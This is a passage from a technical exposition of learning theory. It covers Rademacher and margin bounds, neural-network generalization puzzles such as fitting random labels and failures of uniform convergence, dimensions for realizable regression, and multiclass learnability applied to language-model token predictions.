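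L_D(f) ≤ L_S(f) + 2 Rad_S(ℓ∘F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The first term on the right is the sample loss, the second accounts for choosing f after seeing the data, and the third accounts for the chance of an unusual sample. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the third term is 0.049.

The proof begins like the binary one, by comparing S with a second sample and swapping examples between them at random. The expected largest gap is then at most the expected largest value of (1/m) Σ σᵢ(ℓ′ᵢ − ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ and ℓ′ᵢ are the losses of f on the i-th examples of the two samples. Splitting this sum in two bounds the expected largest gap by twice the expected Rademacher complexity. The binary proof counts labelings at this point, which is unnecessary here.

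The last step replaces expected values with values on the sample. Changing one example changes the largest gap and the complexity by at most 1/m each. McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's, implies that such a quantity differs from its average in a given direction by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ/2. The proof applies this once to the gap and once to the complexity. Because the complexity is multiplied by 2 in the bound, the two deviations add up to at most 3 times the square root, which explains the factor of 3.

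### Linear functions

Let F contain the functions w·x with weight vectors of length at most B, and let all inputs have length at most R. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of σ₁x₁ + … + σ_m x_m, so the supremum is B/m times the length of this sum. As in the proof for fat_γ, the squared length averages the sum of the inputs' squared lengths, which is at most mR². The average length is therefore at most R√m, and

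Rad_S(F) ≤ BR/√m.

For B = R = 1 and m = 10,000 this is 0.01, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or ten million.

### From predictions to losses

The generalization bound needs the complexity of the losses, not of the predictions. The contraction inequality, which Bartlett and Mendelson credit to Ledoux and Talagrand, connects them. If changing a prediction by t changes its loss by at most Lt, then

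Rad_S(ℓ∘F) ≤ L · Rad_S(F).

The proof replaces one loss at a time. Fix all the signs except σ₁, and let A(f) be the rest of the sum for f. Averaging over σ₁ = +1 and σ₁ = −1 gives half the largest value, over pairs f and g, of

ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) − ℓ(g(x₁), y₁) + A(f) + A(g).

The two losses differ by at most L|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. Since f and g are interchangeable, we can drop the absolute value, which leaves the average for the class with L·f(x₁) in place of the first loss. Repeating this for the other points proves the inequality.

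As with covers, L is 1 for the absolute loss and 2 for the squared loss on values between 0 and 1. For the linear class with B = R = 1 and labels between −1 and 1, the absolute loss ranges from 0 to 2, which doubles the confidence term. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, every function's true loss is at most 0.02 + 0.098 ≈ 0.12 above its sample loss. The inequality applies only to functions with one output per input, and vector outputs need a different version.

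### All scales at once

An integral, based on a theorem of Richard Dudley, bounds Rademacher complexity by the fat-shattering dimension. For outputs between −1 and 1 and any α between 0 and 1,

Rad_S(F) ≤ Cα + (C/√m) ∫ √(fat_{cγ} ln(2/γ)) dγ,

where γ runs from α to 1, and C and c are constants.

The proof approximates each function with a coarse cover and then adds finer and finer corrections. There are few large corrections and many small ones, but a small correction can correlate only weakly with random signs. A union bound over a single fine cover instead accounts for the number of functions in that cover as if each could produce a gap as large as the whole range of outputs.

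Bartlett and Mendelson state that when fat_γ grows like γ^(−p), the Rademacher complexity falls like 1/√m if p < 2, like 1/√m times logarithmic factors if p = 2, and like m^(−1/p) if p > 2. The increasing functions have p = 1, so about 1/ε² examples suffice instead of 1/ε³. Lipschitz functions on a ten-dimensional cube have p = 10, so halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data.

### Dependence on the data

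fat_γ describes the worst set of inputs, while Rademacher complexity describes the inputs in the sample. Take all functions from an infinite set to [−1, 1]. Their fat-shattering dimension is infinite for γ up to 1, and no algorithm can learn them under every distribution. But if the distribution produces only ten different inputs, a function has only ten values with which to match m signs, and the complexity is at most √(10/m), or 0.03 for 10,000 examples. The linear bound adapts too. Its exact form replaces R with the root mean square length of the sampled inputs, so a few long inputs hardly affect it.

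Bartlett and Mendelson also show that one sample and one set of random signs usually give a good estimate of the complexity. Computing the estimate requires finding the function in the class that best matches those signs. This amounts to training on random labels, which is hard for many classes.

### Margins

The contraction inequality does not apply to the 0-1 loss, because that loss jumps as f(x) crosses the threshold. Margin bounds avoid this problem. With labels +1 and −1, the margin of f on an example (x, y) is y·f(x), which is positive when f(x) has the correct sign and large when f(x) is also far from zero.

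Choose γ > 0 and define the ramp loss as 1 for margins of at most 0 and 0 for margins of at least γ, with a straight line in between. It is never below the 0-1 loss, and its slope is at most 1/γ. The error rate of the thresholded prediction is therefore at most

(share of training points with margin below γ) + (2/γ) Rad_S(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Suppose a linear function with B = R = 1 has a margin of at least 0.5 on all 10,000 training points. Its error rate is then at most 0.04 + 0.049, or about 9%, in any number of dimensions. If the number of dimensions is unlimited, the VC dimension of the sign class is infinite, so a real-valued measure gives a guarantee for a binary problem where the VC bound gives none.

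This does not contradict the theorem that no algorithm can learn the sign class, because some distributions rule out large margins. With 10,000 equally likely perpendicular inputs, as in the earlier counterexample, at most four can have a margin of 0.5, so the first term of the bound is close to 1.

An earlier margin bound, from Bartlett's conference paper *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important…*, uses fat_γ instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most the share of training points with margin below γ plus

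√((2/m)(d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ))),

where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. In the linear example d can be 1,024, and this term only falls to 0.11 with 100 million examples. The Rademacher bound needs about a ten-thousandth of the data.

### The size of the weights

Bartlett applied this bound to networks of sigmoid units and published the full results in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). He argued that small weights limit fat_γ, even when there are many of them, and that this is why networks often need far fewer examples than VC bounds require.

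Suppose that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. For two layers of units, n inputs and coordinates of size at most b, fat_γ is of order b²A⁶ ln n/γ⁴, ignoring further logarithms. This does not depend on the number of hidden units, which can be infinite, because the output unit computes a weighted combination of hidden units with total weight at most A. If we draw k hidden units at random, in proportion to the size of their weights, and average them with the right signs, the typical error is of order A/√k however many hidden units there are, so a narrow layer can approximate a very wide one.

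For a network with l layers, the bound on fat_γ grows like A^(l(l+1)), so doubling A multiplies it by 64 for two layers and by about a billion for five. Bartlett's results support early stopping and weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. However, they assume that each unit's output is bounded, which is not true of ReLUs.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues came close to measuring the Rademacher complexity of working networks. They replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones and retrained the networks with the same settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 categories, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000. The table gives results without weight decay or other explicit regularization.

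| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

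The networks fitted randomly labelled training data almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was no better than guessing. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise.

If a class of functions with values ±1 can match nearly any signs on the sample, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1. For such functions, the 0-1 loss is (1 − y·f(x))/2, so the term 2 Rad_S(ℓ∘F) equals Rad_S(F), and the bound on the error rate is close to 1 or higher. The bound is therefore vacuous even for a network trained on true labels, because that network belongs to the same class as one trained on random labels.

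Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can produce any outputs on m distinct points with n coordinates. The network projects the points onto a line and has one hidden unit for each point, which switches on just before that point. We can then set the output weights in order along the line, so that each unit corrects the value at its own point without changing the values at earlier points. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colors, about 102,000 weights are enough, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million. Without a limit on the weights, fat_γ is therefore also at least 50,000 at every scale.

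Explicit regularization did not fully explain why the networks generalized. The small Inception network still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay on, although AlexNet, another image network, did not. Networks trained on true labels still did well on new images when all regularizers were off.

The experiment rules out an explanation based on the full class of functions a network can represent. Training on true labels may still lead to functions in a much smaller class, such as those computed by networks with smaller weights.

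### Products of layer norms

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proposed such a class. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Since a ReLU never increases distances, a network changes the distance between two inputs by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. For root mean square input length R, the bound on the error rate is, ignoring logarithms and constants,

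(share of training points with margin below γ) + (s₁s₂…s_k) · T · R/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/m).

Here s₁, …, s_k are the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and T depends on how far each weight matrix is from a fixed reference matrix, relative to the weight matrix's spectral norm. With several categories, the margin is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score. The product of the spectral norms appears in the proof because an error in approximating one layer can grow in every later layer. If each spectral norm is 2, the product is about 1,000 for ten layers and about a million for twenty.

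Dividing by the margin matters because multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies both the product and the margins by 1,000 without changing any predicted label. When the three researchers trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but after they divided by the norms, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The product also kept growing after the gap between test and training error had leveled off, but it stopped growing once they divided it by the margins. The measure thus tracked the difficulty of the task, which the complexity of the whole class cannot do.

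In a later test, the spectral bound grew with the amount of training data, even though the test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once 99% of the training data had a margin of at least 10. With m training examples, the test error fell as m^(−0.43), but the spectral bound and a similar one grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error was about a third as large and the bounds were more than six times as large. The cause was the product of spectral norms, which grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples.

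### When uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear problem in which uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous guarantee even with the best choice of class. That class is the smallest one uniform convergence could use, and it contains only the functions that the algorithm returns on typical samples.

Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second is noise: D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, whose squares add up to about 32. D is much larger than m. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the weights on the first part to 2mu and the weights on the second part to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

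- On a new point, the first part contributes 4y to the output. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the training noise and contributes little, so the prediction is correct.
- On a training point, the point's own noise adds about 32y. The output is about 36y, which is also correct.
- If we reverse the noise of a training point, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong.

The function learned from a sample S has a true error close to 0, but it is wrong on every point of the sample S′ made by reversing the noise of all the training points in S. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely as S. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of samples, but excluding one from almost every such pair would remove about half of them. The largest gap between true error and error on the sample is therefore close to 1.

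In a second test, the two categories were spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell them apart well, and its test error fell like 1/√m as the number of training points m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

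The result concerns two-sided bounds. On S′ the sample error is far above the true error, which does not matter if one only wants an upper bound on the true error. The argument might not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no simple way to make the existing tools one-sided. They also used networks without explicit regularization, and left open whether weight decay would restore uniform convergence.

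The result also does not conflict with the equivalence of learnability and uniform convergence, which concerns all distributions at once. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

### Replies and later results

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned function. They split the learned function's gap between true and sample loss into the substitute's gap and the differences between the two functions' losses. In linear regression with more weights than examples, their substitute is the function the same method would have learned from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence holds for the substitutes, but the differences have to be bounded by other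 arguments.

Another reply narrows the class to functions with zero training error. In the linear example, the function learned from S is wrong on all of S′, so it no longer counts when S′ is the sample. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Every weight vector of length at most B that fits the training data exactly has a true squared loss of at most slightly more than B²R²/m, where R² is the average squared length of an input. This bound is the square of the Rademacher bound BR/√m. It is tight enough to show that, under suitable conditions on the inputs, the shortest weight vector that fits noisy labels exactly approaches the lowest possible loss. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for non-Gaussian inputs.

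The spheres are a special case. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, analyzed infinitely wide ReLU networks whose only offset is in the output layer. Without that offset, the output scales with the input's length, so moving a point to the other sphere cannot change its predicted label. A large enough offset removes the failure, both in theory and in their experiments. They doubt that the example reveals a deeper problem with neural networks, but their remedy does not affect the linear construction.

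Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They considered every method that estimates the true error from only the training set, the learned function and the class. If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, any such estimate is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. They think this covers Rademacher and spectral-norm bounds for large networks, but acknowledge that others disagree. In this setting, a tight bound needs assumptions about the algorithm or the data. Measuring the error on held-out examples still works, but does not explain why a network generalizes.

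Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that Rademacher complexity does not explain these results but argues that they are not unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method for fitting functions, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. Wilson favors bounds that give each function its own weight in advance, as in the weighted finite-class bound. These bounds depend on the complexity of the function that training returns, not on the other functions in the class that could have fitted noise.

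## Noise-free labels, where finite fat-shattering dimension is not necessary

For two-valued classes, clean labels reduce the number of examples a learner needs but do not change which classes are learnable, because realizable and agnostic learning both require a finite VC dimension. For real-valued classes, agnostic learning is possible if and only if fat_γ is finite at every scale, an equivalence that Aiyer and colleagues made exact. But if one function in the class produces every label exactly, a learner can succeed even when fat_γ is infinite.

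On a shattered set, the one bit in a binary label gives no information about the labels of the other points, but an exact real-valued label can encode the entire function. The fat-shattering dimension does not measure this extra information because it depends only on which side of a threshold each output lies.

### A function hidden in its own outputs

Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, give an example that they trace to the 1994 paper by Bartlett and colleagues on learning from noisy values. Divide the inputs into d groups, numbered from 0 to d − 1, and give each function d bits b₀, …, b_{d−1}. On every input in group j, the function outputs

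f(x) = ¾ b_j + ⅛ (b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + … + b_{d−1}/2^(d−1)).

The second term is the same for all inputs and always less than 1/4, so outputs in group j are at least 3/4 if b_j is 1 and below 1/4 if b_j is 0.

Suppose d = 3 and the bits are 1, 0, 1. The second term is ⅛(1 + 0 + ¼) = 0.15625, so the function outputs 0.90625 in groups 0 and 2, and 0.15625 in group 1. If the learner receives one example from group 0, its label is 0.90625. Since the label is above 0.75, the learner subtracts 0.75, which leaves 0.15625. Multiplying by 8 gives 1.25, or 1.01 in binary, whose digits are the three bits. These bits determine the function in all three groups. ERM also finds this function, because no other function in the class outputs 0.90625 at this input.

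Yet if we take one point from each group and use a threshold of 1/2, the class shatters these d points with a margin of 1/4. It can't shatter a larger set, because any larger set contains two points from the same group, and those always have equal outputs. So fat_γ equals d for every γ up to 1/4.

Using infinitely many groups and all bit strings with finitely many 1s gives a single class with infinite fat_γ. No two of these strings have the same sum, so one example still identifies the function. Attias and colleagues instead take the union of the classes for all d. The groups must then match across values of d, because strings that differ only in trailing zeros have the same sum.

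### Rounding, noise and approximate fits

Rounding each label to the nearest whole number removes the hidden description and leaves only the bit of the label's own group, 0 or 1. If there are far more groups than examples, the earlier coin-toss argument for agnostic learning applies with a margin of 1/4, so no learner can guarantee an excess loss much below 1/4.

Much weaker noise is enough, such as independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each label. The bit b₂₀ adds about 1.2 × 10^(−7) to the hidden number, while the average of n noisy labels is typically off by 0.01/√n, so reading that bit from the hidden number takes about 7 billion examples. Each further bit takes four times as many as the one before. The learner could instead look for the jump of 3/4 in group 20, but then it needs an example from that group. This agrees with the 1994 theorem, under which learning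 from noisy values requires a finite fat_γ. Finite precision also sets a limit, since a 16-bit label carries at most 16 bits of description.

A learner that fits exact labels only approximately can also fail. Suppose every bit of the correct function is 0, so all labels are 0, and the distribution is spread evenly over 2n groups numbered 21 or higher. After n examples, at least half of these groups are unseen. The function with 1s for exactly the unseen groups outputs less than 1.2 × 10^(−7) on every training example, so training that stops at a loss of 0.000001 could return it, even though its true loss is above 3/8. In *Function Learning from Interpolation*, Anthony and Bartlett ask for which classes every algorithm that approximately fits the examples succeeds, and they again answer in terms of fat_γ.

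*From Learnable Objects to Learnable Random Objects* examines classes built by replacing the objects in a base class with random ones. It reports that agnostic learnability carries over to the new class, but realizable learnability sometimes does not.

### When every ERM succeeds

The near-zero function in the last example has a tiny but nonzero sample loss and a large true loss at every sample size, so the class does not have uniform convergence. ERM still succeeds because it outputs only functions with a sample loss of exactly 0. Attias and colleagues introduce the scaled graph dimension to describe when requiring zero sample loss is enough for ERM to succeed.

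A class γ-graph-shatters a set of points if there is a value vᵢ for each point such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class equals vᵢ exactly at each point in the subset and differs from vᵢ by more than γ at each of the others. The γ-graph dimension is the size of the largest such set. For the hidden descriptions, this dimension is 1, because a function's exact value at one point determines its values everywhere else.

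Every ERM learns a class from exact labels if and only if the class's γ-graph dimension is finite at every scale γ. To see why finiteness is necessary, suppose 2n shattered points are equally likely and the correct function equals vᵢ at the i-th point. After n examples, an ERM may return a function that fits the sample perfectly but is off by more than γ at every unseen point.

The proof of the other direction resembles the binary one. Each function f gives a pair (x, y) the label 1 if f(x) = y, the label 0 if f(x) and y differ by more than γ, and no label otherwise. The VC dimension of these partial labelings is the γ-graph dimension, and filling in the missing labels produces a list of labelings short enough for the union bound.

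Some classes are learnable even though many ERMs fail. The following example is a variant of a construction in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou, 2026). For every finite set A of positive integers, let h_A be 0 on A and a constant between 1/2 and 1 everywhere else, with a different constant for each A.

A simple learner predicts 0 everywhere unless the sample contains a nonzero label, which identifies the function to return. If nonzero labels have probability above ε, a sample of m examples contains none with probability at most e^(−εm). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 examples are enough. But if the distribution is uniform on 2n integers and all labels are 0, an ERM may return the function that is 0 only on the integers in the sample, with a true loss above 1/4. The same construction works for any finite set of integers, so the γ-graph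 dimension is infinite for every γ up to 1/2.

### The one-inclusion graph

Attias and colleagues characterize learnability by any algorithm using the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used for binary labels in 1994. For n fixed inputs, each function in the class gives a list of n outputs, and these lists are the vertices of the graph. An edge contains all lists that agree at n − 1 of the inputs and may differ at the remaining one.

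Each edge corresponds to a prediction problem in which the learner knows n − 1 labels exactly and must predict the remaining one. An orientation chooses one list from each edge, which fixes the learner's prediction in every such problem. For a given correct list, if the test point is equally likely to be any of the n inputs, the probability of an error larger than γ is the fraction of the n positions at which the prediction is off by more than γ when that position's label is missing.

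The γ-one-inclusion-graph (OIG) dimension is the largest n for which the graph on some n inputs has a finite part where every orientation gives at least one list a count above n/3. A class is learnable from exact labels if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale γ.

For the hidden descriptions, any known label determines the missing one, so with two or more inputs every count is 0 and the dimension is 1. For the finite sets, suppose the learner predicts the smallest value that fits the known labels. It makes an error only if the missing label is nonzero and all the known labels are 0, so every count is at most 1.

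When the OIG dimension is finite, a good orientation gives a learner whose error exceeds γ on at most about a third of new inputs. Attias and colleagues improve this learner by retraining it on reweighted examples and taking the median of the resulting predictions, much as in the compression scheme for squared loss. The median is within γ of every training label, and a small part of the sample is enough to reconstruct it. Together, these two properties bound its error on new inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is the OIG dimension divided by ε, which is close to optimal.

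The method is not computationally efficient. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) proves that, even in a setting where one exact example is enough for zero error, a learner that can access the class only through an ERM procedure cannot learn efficiently. Exact and arbitrary labels also call for different dimensions in list regression, where the learner may offer several predictions and only one has to be close. *A Characterization of List Regression* (2024) uses a version of the OIG dimension for exact labels and a version of fat_γ for arbitrary (agnostic) labels.

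### Simpler conditions and an open conjecture

The OIG dimension is hard to calculate because it involves every possible orientation. Two simpler dimensions give conditions that are necessary for learning.

A class γ-Natarajan-shatters a set of points if each point has two values at least 2γ apart and the class contains a function for every combination of these values. Unlike in fat-shattering, the functions must take these values exactly. A learner then can't infer anything about the labels of unseen points from the labels it has seen, so the no-free-lunch argument works even with exact labels. If each point's value is chosen by a fair coin flip, the expected error on an unseen point is at least γ. Attias and colleagues credit this necessary condition to Hans Ulrich Simon, who published it in 1997.

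The scaled Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension relaxes the requirement of two fixed values per point. It is the largest number of points on which the class contains a γ-pseudo-cube, a finite set of output lists with two properties. For every list and every position, another list in the set differs from it only at that position. Whenever two lists differ at only one position, their values there are more than γ apart.

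For example, let a class have these six pairs of outputs on two inputs:

(0, 0), (0, ½), (½, ½), (½, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0).

For each pair, there is another pair that differs only in the first output and one that differs only in the second. The pairs form a pseudo-cube for every γ below 1/2, so the DS dimension is 2. The Natarajan dimension is 1, because no choice of two values for the first input and two for the second has all four combinations among the pairs.

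A no-free-lunch argument shows that a finite DS dimension is necessary. If the correct list of labels is drawn at random from a pseudo-cube, even a learner that knows every label but one is left with at least two equally likely values for the remaining label, more than γ apart. At most one of them is within γ/2 of the prediction, so the expected error on that label is at least γ/4. If the dimension is infinite, this argument applies at every sample size.

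The table orders the conditions from strongest to weakest. Each one implies all those below it.

| Finite at every scale | Meaning for exact labels | Does the next condition down imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fat-shattering dimension | Uniform convergence | No: the hidden descriptions |
| Graph dimension | Every ERM learns the class | No: the finite sets |
| OIG dimension | Some algorithm learns the class | Conjectured: yes |
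| DS dimension | Necessary for learning | Conjectured: no |
| Natarajan dimension | Necessary for learning | – |

Attias and colleagues conjecture that a finite DS dimension at every scale is also sufficient. The corresponding statement for classification into any number of categories is a theorem, but its proof does not extend to real values in any obvious way. The conjecture still appears to be open. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proves a related conjecture from 2014 about the density of one-inclusion graphs, but that result concerns categories and does not settle the question for real values.

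Exact labels also reduce the number of examples needed when fat_γ is finite. Ignoring logarithms, that number is of order fat_{cε}/ε for some constant c, rather than a fat-shattering dimension times 1/ε².

### Combining several fitted functions

Since the OIG learner is impractical, Høgsgaard and colleagues study how well a learner can do by fitting several functions exactly and combining their predictions. They measure the probability of an error larger than γ, and ε is the target for that probability. In the table, d is the γ-graph dimension, and the rates omit constants.

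| Method | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Median of three ERM functions trained on separate samples | at most d/ε for every class |
| Any finite number of functions from the class, with a prediction between their smallest and largest values | at least d/ε for some classes |
| Any single function from the class | at least (d/ε) ln(1/ε) for some classes |

The median is off by more than γ only if at least two of the three functions are. Let p(x) be the probability that a function trained on a random sample is off by more than γ at x. The functions come from independent samples, so the median fails at x with probability at most 3p(x)². If p(x) is 0.1 everywhere, this bound is 0.03. If p(x) is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, the median fails on that tenth, just as a single function does. Høgsgaard and colleagues exclude the second case for large samples by showing that inputs with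 p(x) near 1 have a total probability of order d/n.

The lower bound for single functions comes from a class in which each function is nonzero on d − 1 of the k points in a block. The labels in the sample are all 0, and the learner has to guess which points have probability zero so that it can put the nonzero values there. When k is about d/ε, it must first see nearly all the points with positive probability, which takes about k ln(k/d) draws. The median of three functions avoids this difficulty because it is 0 wherever two of them are 0.

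For some learnable classes, no finite combination of functions from the class works. In the class of finite sets, a careful ERM could succeed by returning a function that is 0 on every integer up to the largest in the sample. Høgsgaard and colleagues rule this out with blocks of k points, where each function is 0 on only √k points of one block and takes a value above γ, unique to that function, everywhere else. Any m functions are 0 on at most m√k points of the block, a tiny share when k is large. At nearly all the unseen points whose correct value is 0, every selected function is above γ, and so is any prediction between their values. The probability of an error above γ can therefore be as close to 1 as desired, for any fixed sample size. Predicting 0 until a nonzero label appears still learns the class, but that prediction lies outside the range of the selected functions' values.

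### Where exact labels occur

Real-valued labels can be exact when one network learns from another network's numerical outputs (distillation). *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that when examples arrive in rounds, a learner can learn a network of k ReLUs from its exact outputs with a total loss that grows no faster than k², up to logarithmic factors.

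Even with exact outputs, the problem is realizable only if some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly, which is usually impossible when the student is much smaller than the teacher. Rounded probabilities and sampled tokens also lose the low-order digits. Even the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input, because parallel hardware may add the numbers in a different order from run to run.

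Text does not provide exact labels of this kind. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so the next token is drawn from a distribution rather than determined by a fixed function. Human ratings vary between raters and often use a scale with only a few levels. The agnostic theory applies to such data.

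## Vector outputs, token probabilities and the logarithmic loss

A language model predicts the next token of a text by giving a real number, or score, to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prediction is a vector of K = 50,257 scores z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

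With a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities.

A guarantee for such a model can apply to the highest-scoring token, the whole vector of probabilities, or the loss on the token that comes next. Suppose three tokens can follow some opening words, with true probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares five predictions. The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability vectors. The logarithmic loss, measured in nats, is −ln p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the token y that comes next.

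| Prediction | Error rate of the top token | Distance from the truth | Average logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 40% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 40% | 0.26 | 1.09 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | 0.38 | 1.85 |
| 0.45, 0.46, 0.09 | 70% | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 40% | 0.10 | infinite |

The prediction with 0.98 has the right top token, but its logarithmic loss is higher than the 1.10 of a uniform guess. The prediction with 0.46 has the wrong top token and a much lower loss. If a prediction assigns zero probability to a token that can occur, its average loss is infinite, even if its vector is close to the true probabilities.

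Conversely, a low enough loss guarantees that the vector is accurate. By Pinsker's inequality, the vector's average logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at least twice the square of the distance between them, so an excess of 0.02 nats implies a distance of at most 0.1.

### The top token

If only the top token matters, the model is a classifier with K labels. Balas Natarajan extended the VC dimension to such classifiers in 1989. The Natarajan dimension is defined like its scaled version in the previous section, except that each point's two labels only have to differ. When K = 2, it equals the VC dimension. The K constant functions, each of which always predicts its own token, have Natarajan dimension 1 however large the vocabulary is.

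A finite Natarajan dimension is necessary for learning with any set of labels, as *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (2023) explains, but it is sufficient only if the set is finite. The reason is that a class of Natarajan dimension d with K labels produces at most m^d K^(2d) labelings of m points, and this bound is polynomial in m but is infinite if K is infinite.

With infinitely many labels, learnability depends on the Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension. This is the largest number of points on which the class contains a pseudo-cube, as in the scaled version, but with no minimum gap between labels. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) proves that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, and that some classes with finite Natarajan dimension are not learnable.

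ERM can also fail when there are infinitely many labels. It fails for the earlier class of functions that are 0 on a finite set and take a unique value elsewhere, even though both dimensions of that class are only 1 when we treat the values as labels.

For agnostic learning, both dimensions matter. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, proved that, ignoring logarithms and the confidence level, the number of examples needed is at most

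Nat/ε² + DS^1.5/ε,

where Nat and DS are the two dimensions. Pabbaraju has since reduced DS^1.5 to DS, which matches the lower bound. If Nat is 10 and DS is 1,000, both terms are 100,000 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001 the Natarajan term is 10 million and the DS term only 1 million, so the Natarajan dimension determines the cost of high accuracy.

The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues first learns a short list of candidate labels for each input and then learns to choose among them. The DS dimension determines how many examples it needs to build the list, and the Natarajan dimension how many it needs to choose. The algorithm ensures that whenever a good function in the class is correct, its label is almost always on the list. It would not be enough for the list to contain the observed label often. Suppose the label is 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise equally likely to be any of 1 to 100, and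 the class contains only constant functions. The list 1, …, 100 contains the label two thirds of the time, but a classifier that must choose from it is right less than 1% of the time, while the best constant, 0, is right a third of the time.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* that the excess error is smaller when the best function in the class is nearly perfect. If that function's error rate is L*, the excess error after m examples is of order √(L*·Nat/m) + DS/m, up to logarithms. With L* = 0.0001, the first term is a hundredth of its worst-case size. The reduction is much smaller for text, because several tokens can often follow the same words. If the best function is wrong half the time, the first term shrinks only by a factor of 1.4.

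A given model has a fixed vocabulary, so the Natarajan dimension determines whether its top token is learnable. But Cohen and colleagues mention language modeling as a case where the set of labels keeps growing as new words appear. Their bound remains useful there because it does not depend on the number of labels, K.

### One coordinate at a time

Learning the vector itself is a regression problem with K outputs. For a class F of functions with values in [0, 1]^K, let F_k contain the k-th coordinate of every function in F. Raman, Subedi and Tewari proved in *A Characterization of Multioutput Learnability* (2024) that F is agnostically learnable if and only if every F_k is. By the theorem for single outputs, this means that every F_k has finite fat_γ at every scale γ.

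The theorem covers two kinds of loss. The first is a sum over coordinates, where each term is a nondecreasing function of |f_k(x) − y_k| that is zero at zero and has bounded slope, such as the absolute or squared loss. The second is any norm of the difference between prediction and target, such as its length or its largest absolute coordinate.

We can learn F by training one learner on each coordinate, with accuracy ε/K and failure probability δ/K, and combining their predictions into a vector. By the union bound, all K learners succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, and their excess losses then add up to at most ε. The combined function may lie outside F, which agnostic learning allows.

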